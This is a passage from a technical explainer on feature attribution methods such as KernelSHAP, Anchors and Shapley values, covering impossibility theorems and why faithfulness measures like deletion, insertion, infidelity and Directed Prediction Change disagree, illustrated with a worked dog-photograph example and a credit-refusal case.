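Each row sums to 0.85, the difference between the model's outputs for the full image and the empty one, so the averages also sum to 0.85, apart from rounding. The values in the two maps in the first section don't add up to this difference.

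With many regions there are too many masks to run, so Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample by running LIME's regression with no limit on the number of regions and with a different weight:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

Here k is the number of visible regions and C(d, k) is the number of masks with k visible regions. The empty and full images have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model's output on both exactly. The other six masks in the example each have a weight of 1/3.

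We can check by hand that this regression gives the Shapley values. It must match the model's outputs for the fully masked and unmasked images, which fixes φ₀ at 0.10 and the sum of the scores at 0.85. Given that sum, a head score of 0.70 would fit the image of the head alone exactly, and a head score of 0.15 would fit the image without the head. The best fit to both is their average, 0.425. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the body and 0.025 for the grass. These three scores add up to 0.80, so the regression adds a third of the missing 0.05 to each, giving 0.442, 0.367 and 0.042.

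LIME's kernel gives more weight to masks close to the intact image, whereas KernelSHAP's gives more weight to masks that hide either very little or almost everything. With 15 regions, a mask that shows or hides a single region has 1,716 times the weight of one that shows seven. SHAP is therefore less local than LIME with a narrow kernel, because nearly empty images influence SHAP's scores as much as nearly complete ones.

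KernelSHAP samples masks at random when there are too many to run, so its scores also vary from run to run. The regression forces the scores to add up to the correct total every time, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. The scores also depend on whether the replacement values for hidden units must be consistent with the visible units.

### What a sum cannot express

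The exact formula for the example needs terms for combinations of regions:

v = 0.10 + 0.70 A + 0.60 B + 0.00 C − 0.50 AB + 0.05 AC + 0.10 BC − 0.10 ABC

A, B and C are 1 when the head, body and grass, respectively, are visible, so the term AB applies only when both the head and the body are visible. Its coefficient of −0.50 is an *interaction* that reflects the redundancy between the head and the body. This redundancy is the most important fact about how this network recognizes the dog.

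Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the regions involved. The head's score is its own 0.70 plus half of −0.50, half of 0.05 and a third of −0.10, which makes 0.442. A region that always added 0.442, whatever else was visible, would get the same score. Readers can't tell from the map which case they are looking at, although hiding the body would make the head nearly indispensable in the first case and leave the region's contribution unchanged in the second.

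The table compares the network with three surrogates. The last one adds a term for every pair of regions to the equally weighted fit.

| Visible regions | Network | Equal-weight linear fit | SHAP | Linear fit plus pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| head | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| body | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| grass | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| head, body | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
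| head, grass | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| body, grass | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| all | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

SHAP matches the network exactly on the empty and full images, but this constraint makes it less accurate on partly masked ones. It predicts 0.51 for the photograph without the head, where the network gives 0.80, and it explains only 67 per cent of the variance. Adding the pair terms raises this to 99.9 per cent and brings every prediction within 0.0125 of the network's output.

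Interactions also make the explanation longer. Fifty regions have 1,225 pairs, far too many to read, and estimating them takes more runs of the network. A practical compromise is to report only the few strongest interactions. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) instead uses interactions to compute ordinary SHAP values, so the reader still sees one number per feature. It assumes that no interaction involves more than k features, which reduces the computation by leaving fewer numbers to estimate.

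### Anchors

A linear explanation also doesn't make clear which inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of "This movie is not bad", which a classifier labels positive. LIME correctly gives "not" a positive weight in this sentence, but a reader may conclude that "not" generally makes the prediction more positive, when in "not good" it makes the prediction more negative.

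An *anchor* is a rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same. For this sentence the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts "positive", almost whatever the other words are. Two quantities describe a rule A, and both depend on a chosen way of generating altered inputs:

precision(A) = the share of altered inputs satisfying A that get the original prediction

coverage(A) = the share of all altered inputs that satisfy A

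Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. Since the exact precision is unknown, Anchors estimates it from altered inputs, sampling more of them for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, until it can accept or reject a rule with high confidence.

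In the three-region photograph, suppose the network answers "dog" whenever the score is above 0.5. A rule with no conditions has a precision of 0.75, because six of the eight masks get that answer. All four masks that show the head get that answer, so the rule "the head is visible" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half. The rule "the body is visible" has the same precision and coverage, but the method would return only one of the two, as a search for a single mask does. A rule requiring both regions would be equally precise but cover only a quarter of the masks.

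For photographs, an anchor's coverage is the share of artificial images it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues fill the hidden regions with pieces of another photograph, so their images include a beagle's face underwater and on a human body. Inception still classified these as "beagle" with more than 90 per cent confidence. This is useful for understanding the network, but the anchor's coverage does not estimate how many real photographs it applies to.

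In a more realistic test, Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to unseen tabular records from three datasets, with three models for each. The rules matched the model's prediction for 93 to 100 per cent of the records they covered, but they covered only 1 to 29 per cent of all records. LIME's explanations, applied to every unseen record, matched the model's prediction for only 66 to 81 per cent.

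In a user study, 26 students predicted a model's answers after seeing explanations, with instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On a dataset about income, students who had seen one anchor answered 43 per cent of the questions and got all of them right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89 per cent and got 68 per cent of those right. With LIME, students therefore answered more of all the questions correctly (roughly 61 per cent against 43), but they also answered about 28 per cent incorrectly. Anchors helped students recognise when not to answer, which matters more in some uses than in others. On a dataset about reoffending, anchors had no such advantage, and students who had seen one explanation of either kind got about 98 per cent of their answers right.

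Anchors are least helpful close to a decision boundary. In one example, the model gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor had to include nine of the twelve attributes in his record. The rule was precise but applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation might give more insight in such a case.

### What the Shapley axioms leave open

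Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the axioms behind Shapley values do not describe what users want to know. They accept the theorem that only Shapley values satisfy these axioms, which is why many people treat them as the principled choice. They use an older version of the axioms, in which players who always contribute the same get the same score, a player who never contributes gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two games equal the sum of the scores for each. The last axiom, additivity, has the weakest justification because it is unclear what adding two games would mean. A game theory textbook they quote calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

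Without additivity, the remaining axioms permit very different scores. For instance, a method could give nothing to regions that never contribute and divide the total equally among the rest. In the example, the head, the body and the grass would then get 0.283 each. Few people would accept that as an explanation, and Kumar and colleagues themselves find additivity necessary for meaningful scores when the model is a sum. Additivity therefore matters, but users should know that they are accepting a rule for sharing credit that does not come from the network.

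Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, SHAP gives every input an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the inputs are 10, 1 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets one third. But raising the 10 by one unit adds 0.1 to the output, while raising the 0.1 by one unit adds 10. The equal split therefore doesn't show which input to change. It can still be defended as an account of why the output is 1 rather than its average of 0, because replacing any one input with its average would make the product zero.

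That second question matters for *recourse*, the researchers' term for the task of getting a better outcome for oneself. In another of their examples, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with x = 1 has a score of 2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. A score of 2 is the maximum, so raising x to 2 would lower the score to 1, although a reader could easily take the positive Shapley value to mean that a higher x would help.

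Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, and they prefer some causes to others. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at a certain temperature and only if it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both, temperature is the better explanation, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley values, 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, rank the causes sensibly but do not show which one was necessary.

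Two later papers compare Shapley values with a strict definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant only if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models where an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one has a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the objection to arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers. The grass in the photograph is a mild case. It belongs to no minimal set, because the head or the body alone is enough for the answer "dog", but its Shapley value is 0.042.

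These results show that a Shapley value of zero doesn't reliably mean "irrelevant". But they show an error in Shapley values only if the scores should measure relevance in this sense. The grass does raise the probability of "dog" slightly, so its average contribution is correctly above zero.

### The impossibility theorems

The most general objection, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference inputs. If a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a linear method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real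 one.

The theorem assumes that the feature takes continuous values and that some reference inputs lie outside the small range around its current value that the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

Suppose a user sees only the score for income and has to decide whether a higher income would raise or lower the probability of getting a loan. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the user's success rate on the least favourable model where it would raise the probability, plus the success rate on the least favourable model where it would lower it, is at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, such as whether a diagnosis depends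 on a watermark.

The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant. Two models that use only income can both give this applicant a probability of 0.6 and the reference population an average of 0.4. Completeness then forces the score for income to be 0.2 in both. Yet near the applicant's income, the first model's output can rise with income while the second's falls, because each model can be adjusted elsewhere to keep the average at 0.4. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

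The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores without knowing more about the model. SHAP satisfies the theorem's requirements, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

It is also a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested both tasks for changes of up to 10 per cent of a feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the tests were about single pixels, so they are weak evidence about heatmaps of whole regions.

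*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) more recently found a stronger link between scores and effects. It changed features by a fixed amount in two tabular datasets and compared the effects on predictions with SHAP and LIME scores. For house prices, the top-ranked feature affected the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one in 94 per cent of cases with either method. For wine quality, the figures were 74 per cent for SHAP and 80 per cent for LIME. The sizes of the scores were much less reliable, as the ratio between the top two features' scores failed to match the ratio between their effects in 33 to 70 per cent of cases.

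This result does not contradict the theorem, because telling the top feature from the bottom one is easier than predicting the direction of a small change, and all the models that qualified for the test were ensembles of decision trees. The result suggests that the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size.

When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to every such model, stay the same across them, and still put one feature above the other. Software has checked the four-line proof. The result is a reason not to read a ranking as a fact about the world, but it does not rule out a faithful explanation of one particular network.

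Several tasks escape Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. If the model is linear, the scores reveal its behaviour exactly. If the user asks only about a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives the answer. For larger changes, the user can simply run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often n random runs will detect a model that responds to a feature:

detection rate = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

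ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect the response 92 per cent of the time and never produce a false positive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 runs.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover questions about hiding a whole region, because a region that is either shown or hidden has no range of nearby values. A direct test is still better for these questions. Running the network once with the head hidden shows whether it still answers "dog", and gives 0.80. Neither the head's Shapley value of 0.442 nor its LIME coefficient of 0.450 provides that answer.

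## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real network, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They hide some units, record the new target score, and check whether it changed as the map implies. The common measures all work roughly this way, but they differ in which units they hide, and some use only the order of the map's scores while others also use their size.

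### Testing the order

The *deletion score* starts from the intact image and hides the units one after another, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. Plotting the target score against the fraction of units hidden gives a curve, and the deletion score is the area under it:

deletion = (1/d) × Σ [v(R_{k−1}) + v(R_k)] / 2, for k = 1 to d

R_k is the set of units still visible after k steps, so R_0 is the whole image. A lower deletion score is better. To compute the *insertion score*, we start from an image containing only replacement values and reveal the units in the same order. The insertion score is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. When the target score is a probability, both scores lie between 0 and 1.

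Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion measures together with RISE. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) later adapted both to networks that locate objects, using the similarity between the original detection and the new one as the target score.

Here is the deletion test on the three-region photograph, for two opposite orders:

| Step | Hide head, body, grass | Hide grass, body, head |
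|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After one region | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| After two regions | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After three regions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Deletion score | 0.475 | 0.742 |

The first deletion score is (0.875 + 0.45 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.475. A random ranking would score 0.636 on average, the mean over the six possible orders. The score of 0.475 is hard to interpret without a random baseline like this one.

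The insertion score for head, body, grass is 0.742. This equals the deletion score for the reverse order because both tests run the network on the same four images. The two scores are always equal if both tests use the same replacement value, but the tests often use different values. Petsiuk and colleagues, for instance, insert pixels into a blurred copy of the photograph.

The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) averages the drops in the target score:

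AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [v(everything) − v(R_k)], for k = 0 to L

L is the number of steps, and a higher AOPC is better. The original version replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares with random colours and averaged the result over a dataset. In the example, AOPC is 0.46 for the head-first order and 0.26 for its reverse. If the test runs to the end, AOPC ranks the maps of one image exactly as the deletion score does, since both average the same outputs. Many tests stop earlier. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies of deletion and insertion that used only 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels.

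None of the three measures depends on the size of the scores. Occlusion, RISE and SHAP rank the head first, then the body, then the grass, so they all get 0.475 for deletion and 0.742 for insertion, even though the scores they assign are very different.

Deletion and insertion can also contradict each other. Suppose one map ranks the body first, then the head, then the grass, while another ranks the head first, then the grass, then the body:

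| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| body, head, grass | 0.492 | 0.708 |
| head, grass, body | 0.675 | 0.725 |

The body-first map scores much better on deletion, because hiding its top two regions removes the whole dog. The head-first map scores slightly better on insertion, because the head is the best single region and the body adds little once the head is visible. Stopping early can also reverse the ranking. After one step, the head-first map has the higher AOPC (0.075 against 0.05), but after three steps the body-first map does (0.45 against 0.31).

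*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found a similar reversal on ImageNet. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, while ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, two methods that trace the output backwards through the network, both scored 0.28. On deletion, where lower is better, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT scored 0.014 and RISE scored 0.044.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes the disagreement between deletion and insertion to their starting points, since deletion begins with nearly complete images and insertion with nearly empty ones. Sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they reveal more of the secondary evidence early. The paper prefers deletion because its first images are closer to the real photograph. That is a good reason to use deletion when testing whether the highlighted regions are necessary for the prediction,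 but testing whether they are sufficient requires insertion.

The scores also vary widely between studies. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), occlusion had a lower insertion score than the random control on three of four networks. On the first network, occlusion scored 0.154, the random control 0.233 and RISE 0.546. Yet in Petsiuk and colleagues' own comparison, occlusion was not far behind RISE. An insertion score is therefore hard to interpret without the settings and the random control from the same experiment.

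### Testing a selection

Explanations of text often consist of a few highlighted words without scores. There are two common measures for a highlighted set R:

comprehensiveness(R) = v(everything) − v(everything except R)

sufficiency(R) = v(everything) − v(R)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depends on the highlighted words. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because a low value means the highlighted words alone preserve the prediction.

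If we highlight only the dog's head, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0.15. That is fairly good for sufficiency but poor for comprehensiveness, because the network can still recognize the dog from its body when the head is removed. If we highlight the head and the body, comprehensiveness rises to 0.85 and sufficiency falls to 0.05.

To apply these measures to an attribution map, researchers must choose a cut-off, such as the top two units. The order and size of the scores within the selected set don't affect the result. One variant averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, so the order matters to some extent.

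Two related measures add noise to features instead of removing them. The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is x with noise added to the top k features, and should be high. The *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) is the same average with noise added to all the other features instead, and should be low. Both are usually averaged over several values of k. Because both use absolute changes, a rise in the target score counts the same as a fall.

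### Testing the sizes

If the scores in a map are supposed to show how much each unit contributes, we can add up the scores of several units and compare the sum with the drop from hiding them together. *Faithfulness correlation* does this for random sets T of a fixed size:

correlation, over sets T, between Σ φ_i for i in T and v(everything) − v(everything except T)

When each set contains one unit, the measure compares each unit's score with the drop from hiding that unit alone. Doubling every score or adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the correlation, so the measure tests only the scores' relative size.

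*Infidelity* is stricter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

I is the change made to the input, and the user chooses how to draw it. It can be noise, for example, or the removal of a patch. When the test hides a set T of regions, the formula becomes

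infidelity = average over T of [Σ φ_i for i in T − (v(everything) − v(everything except T))]²

Lower is better. The next table gives the correlation for single-region removals, and infidelity both for those three removals and for all seven ways of hiding at least one region:

| Map | Head | Body | Grass | Correlation | Infidelity, one region hidden | Infidelity, all seven removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
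| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.095 |
| SHAP | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.042 | 0.94 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| RISE | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.675 | 0.94 | 0.487 | 1.159 |

Infidelity can distinguish maps that deletion and insertion cannot, but the result depends on which removals the test includes. Occlusion scores perfectly when the test hides one region at a time, but worse than SHAP when the test includes all seven removals, mainly because it greatly underestimates the drop from hiding the whole dog.

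RISE does badly on both versions because its averages aren't designed to add up to a drop in the prediction. RISE and SHAP have the same correlation, 0.94, because their scores in this example differ only by a scale and a shift.

Yeh and colleagues prove that which map scores best depends largely on the choice of removals. Occlusion is optimal if the test hides one unit at a time, Shapley values if it draws masks with KernelSHAP's weights, and the gradient in the limit of tiny changes to one input value. This result shows what each method is good at predicting, but it also means that researchers can make their preferred method look faithful by testing it on the removals for which it is optimal.

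None of the three maps has the lowest possible infidelity for the seven equally weighted removals. The map that does gives 0.381 to the head, 0.306 to the body and −0.019 to the grass, and its infidelity is 0.027. Revealing the grass doesn't lower the target score in any of the eight images, yet its negative score suggests that it counts against "dog". A map with the lowest possible infidelity can therefore still contain a score with the wrong sign.

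For trained models too, the order of the scores looks more trustworthy on some tests than on others. In the wine data that Spieker and colleagues used, SHAP's top-ranked feature usually affected the prediction more than its bottom-ranked one, but the rank correlation between scores and effects across all features was only 0.29. On house prices, the correlation was 0.63.

### Disagreement without noise

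Shanklin and colleagues call two measures *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, the measures rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Deletion and insertion meet this definition in the photograph. Shanklin and colleagues use one small model with four features to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness do too.

The model's target score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The infidelity test uses these four removals, and the other two measures use each map's top two features:

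| Scores in the map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different map highest. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features are almost useless together, with a score of only 1. The model is contrived, although adding a feature never lowers its output. It shows that even exact measurements can disagree.

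Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as agreement with the explanation, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. They rewrite eight measures in terms of these choices. The table lists the same choices for the main measures described above, along with the part of the map each measure tests.

| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the map's favour | How the results combine | What it tests |
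|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, AOPC | Top-ranked units hidden, one more each time | A low target score | Average | Order |
| Insertion | Only top-ranked units visible, one more each time | A high target score | Average | Order |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected units hidden | A large drop | One comparison | Selection |
| Sufficiency | Only selected units visible | A small drop | One comparison | Selection |
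| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets hidden | Larger sums go with larger drops | Correlation | Relative size |
| Infidelity | Any chosen changes | The sum equals the drop | Mean squared error | Exact size |

On this view, the measures test different claims about the same map. Highlighting a region, for example, could mean that the prediction depends on that region or that the region is enough for the prediction. In the photograph, the head is enough for the prediction, but the prediction does not depend on it.

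### How noisy are the measures?

The competing explanation is that the measures all estimate the same quantity, but imprecisely. If so, they would agree if each used enough images and samples.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this possibility with methods from psychological testing. They treated each photograph as a judge that scores several explanation methods, and checked whether the judges agreed on the ranking. Their statistic is Krippendorff's α:

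α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means every photograph produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. The study also tested whether the scores of different explanation methods rise and fall together across images, and whether different measures agree about maps from the same method.

Tomsett and colleagues used one network, which classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 86 per cent accuracy. They compared four explanation methods and an edge detector, which produces a plausible-looking map without using the network. They scored the maps with AOPC, hiding either the most important or the least important pixels first, and with the correlation for single pixels, replacing hidden pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

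The measures had high variance, were sensitive to implementation details, and could be unreliable for individual maps. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the measures were not measuring the same notion of fidelity, and that published rankings of explanation methods can therefore be untrustworthy.

That was an important warning, but the results don't settle which explanation of the disagreement is right. Noise would weaken the correlation between two measures even if both measured the same thing. Rankings can also differ between photographs without being noisy, because a method may explain some photographs better than others. With a fixed replacement colour, AOPC involves no random sampling, so something else must make it vary.

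*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what sampling noise can do. This benchmark tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One network was convolutional, which means it builds up its representation from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other seven were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to each other, or hybrids of the two designs.

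Faithfulness correlation could not separate the methods. Their average scores ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test across the networks gave p = 0.57, so the data are compatible with no consistent difference. Each image's score came from 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each covering less than half a per cent of the image. If the true correlation is zero, estimates from 20 samples have a standard deviation of about 0.23 by chance alone. The observed standard deviation between images was 0.22 to 0.25, so the score for a single image was apparently little more than sampling noise.

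This noise cannot be the only cause, because averaging over 1,000 independent images would reduce it to less than 0.01. Some differences between methods on one network may well be real, but they did not recur on the other networks. How the maps were prepared may also have affected the result. Nishankar and colleagues replaced every score with its absolute value before the tests, so a pixel that counts against the predicted class looks like one that supports it. This makes the sums in a faithfulness correlation wrong even if the original map was accurate.

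A second faithfulness measure, which hides 448 pixels at a time, separated the methods slightly better, but the result was inconclusive after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). The measure's scores also changed sign between networks. Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activations with their gradients, scored 0.229 on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT-S.

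The benchmark therefore offers no reliable ranking by faithfulness. It does rank the methods by other properties:

| Property | Best average rank |
|---|---|
| Highest point of the map falls in a box around the object | SmoothGrad |
| Map changes little when the image changes slightly | RISE |
| Map concentrates its scores in a small area | LIME |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. It ranked first for agreement with human annotations, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Stability doesn't establish faithfulness either, since a constant explanation is the most stable one possible, as Yeh and colleagues point out. RISE's maps were by far the flattest in the benchmark, which may partly explain why they changed so little.

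Even the ranking by location transferred poorly from one network to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 (1 would mean identical rankings). Grad-CAM hit the box 98 per cent of the time on ResNet-50 but only 55 per cent on the transformer EfficientViT-B2, which is worse than the rate of about 61 per cent expected there from a random point.

### Two exact maps, two verdicts

Linear models provide the best evidence that some measures test different things, because their correct explanations are simple to calculate. Suppose the target score is 2x, the feature x is −1, and its replacement value is 0. The gradient and the feature's contribution can both be calculated exactly, but they have opposite signs. The gradient is 2, since raising x by one raises the score by 2. The contribution is −2, since the score is 2 lower than it would be at the replacement value.

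When a deletion test changes x from −1 to 0, the score rises by 2, which fits the contribution of −2. But if we read the gradient of 2 as evidence that the feature supports the prediction, the rise makes the gradient appear wrong.

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, found this problem in practice. They used a linear model and a neural network on each of two datasets, one of home-equity loans and one of skin lesions. The ordinary test hides features first in order from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measures the area between the two curves. On the linear models, the gradient did only marginally better on this test than random scores.

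Their alternative, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), takes account of the direction in which each feature moves:

DPC at one step = sign(attribution) × sign(change in the feature) × (change in the target score)

In the example, this gives (+1) × (+1) × (+2) = 2, which is positive because the score moved in the direction that the gradient predicts. With DPC, the gradient did much better than the other methods on the linear models. But DeepLiftSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values that gives exact contributions for a linear model, often scored worse than random on the loan data. In each test, one exact explanation therefore scores close to or below the random control. More samples could not remove this contradiction, because neither test uses random sampling.

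Iselborn and colleagues also compared DPC with a version of infidelity that adds small amounts of noise to the input. They tried 4,744 configurations of seven explanation methods, with far more settings for LIME than for any other. Low infidelity is good and high DPC is good, so a negative correlation means that the two measures agree:

| Model | All methods except LIME | LIME only |
|---|---|---|
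| Loans, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Loans, neural network | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skin lesions, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin lesions, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

The measures agree moderately for most methods but disagree strongly for LIME on the neural network for loans. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this partly to outliers and partly to the narrow range of the infidelity scores. Some LIME settings produced almost empty maps, which got the worst infidelity scores. Under DPC, maps that point in the wrong direction scored even lower than the almost empty ones. The researchers prefer the DPC ranking because users can see that an empty map is useless but may believe a wrong one.

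That preference is sensible, but it rests on which mistake harms users more, not on which map is closer to the model's behaviour. The argument is also somewhat one-sided, because Iselborn and colleagues take agreement with infidelity as evidence that DPC measures the right property, and disagreement as evidence that DPC measures it better.

DPC's practical advantage is clearer. It needed 40 network runs per image, compared with 640 for infidelity, and was eight to ten times faster. It also gives the same result every time. Iselborn and colleagues call it trustworthy for that reason, but Tomsett and colleagues note that a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. On the skin photographs, each of DPC's 20 steps replaces about 2,500 pixels, and a single sign represents all of them. Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is less accurate on such data.

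The disagreement therefore comes partly from noise and partly from the measures testing different claims. Researchers can distinguish these causes in a given study by increasing the number of samples and images. If the disagreement shrinks, noise was at least partly responsible. If it persists, as it does for the exact explanations of a linear model, the measures are probably testing different claims. The measures may also share a bias, because heavily masked images can be unlike the images the network was trained on, and the network responds to such inputs in unusual ways. Retraining the network on masked images is one attempt to address this bias, but it tests an explanation method rather than a single map.

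### Choosing a measure for credit refusals

Shanklin and colleagues argue that how an explanation is used should determine how its faithfulness is measured. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the model's score among factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

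The first decision is which reference profile to use. The bank's researchers discuss several, but their illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer an applicant who only just qualifies, because the notice should explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved and show where the application fell short. An example in the official guidance also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

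The treatment of interactions is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. If the notice can name two factors, at least three rules are possible:

| Rule | Factors named | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected |
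|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effects when corrected alone | Credit history, credit use | 4 |
| Highest comprehensiveness | Late payments and either credit history or credit use | 7 |

Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 equally between the two factors, giving each 2, so the notice leaves out both. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either of the factors the notice names.

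Ranking factors by their separate effects avoids that problem but fails when factors are redundant. If the model applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one alone changes nothing, so both rank as unimportant. Occlusion makes the dog's head look unimportant for the same reason.

In this example, comprehensiveness identifies the pair whose correction would help most, but it requires the lender to test combinations and gives no basis for choosing between credit history and credit use. The official guidance requires the notice to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and forbids leaving out a principal reason. It prescribes no single method for selecting reasons, so it does not determine which of these lists is right.

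## How much depends on what replaces the hidden part?

The eight scores for the dog photograph depend on what fills the hidden regions. Suppose the 0.80 for the photograph with the dog's head hidden came from a black patch. A blurred patch might have given 0.88, and a painted-in cat's head 0.30. The head's occlusion score would then have been 0.15, 0.07 or 0.65 for the same network and photograph.

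A replacement value should remove the information in the hidden part without creating an *off-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the network's training data. A model can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones, so an explanation based on them can mislead people about the model's normal behaviour. But the replacements that remove the most information also tend to produce the images least like the training data.

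Black is the most common replacement, but it can fail to remove information. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that separates black cats from white cats. Blacking out part of a black cat may add evidence for "black cat", so the score could rise when it should fall.

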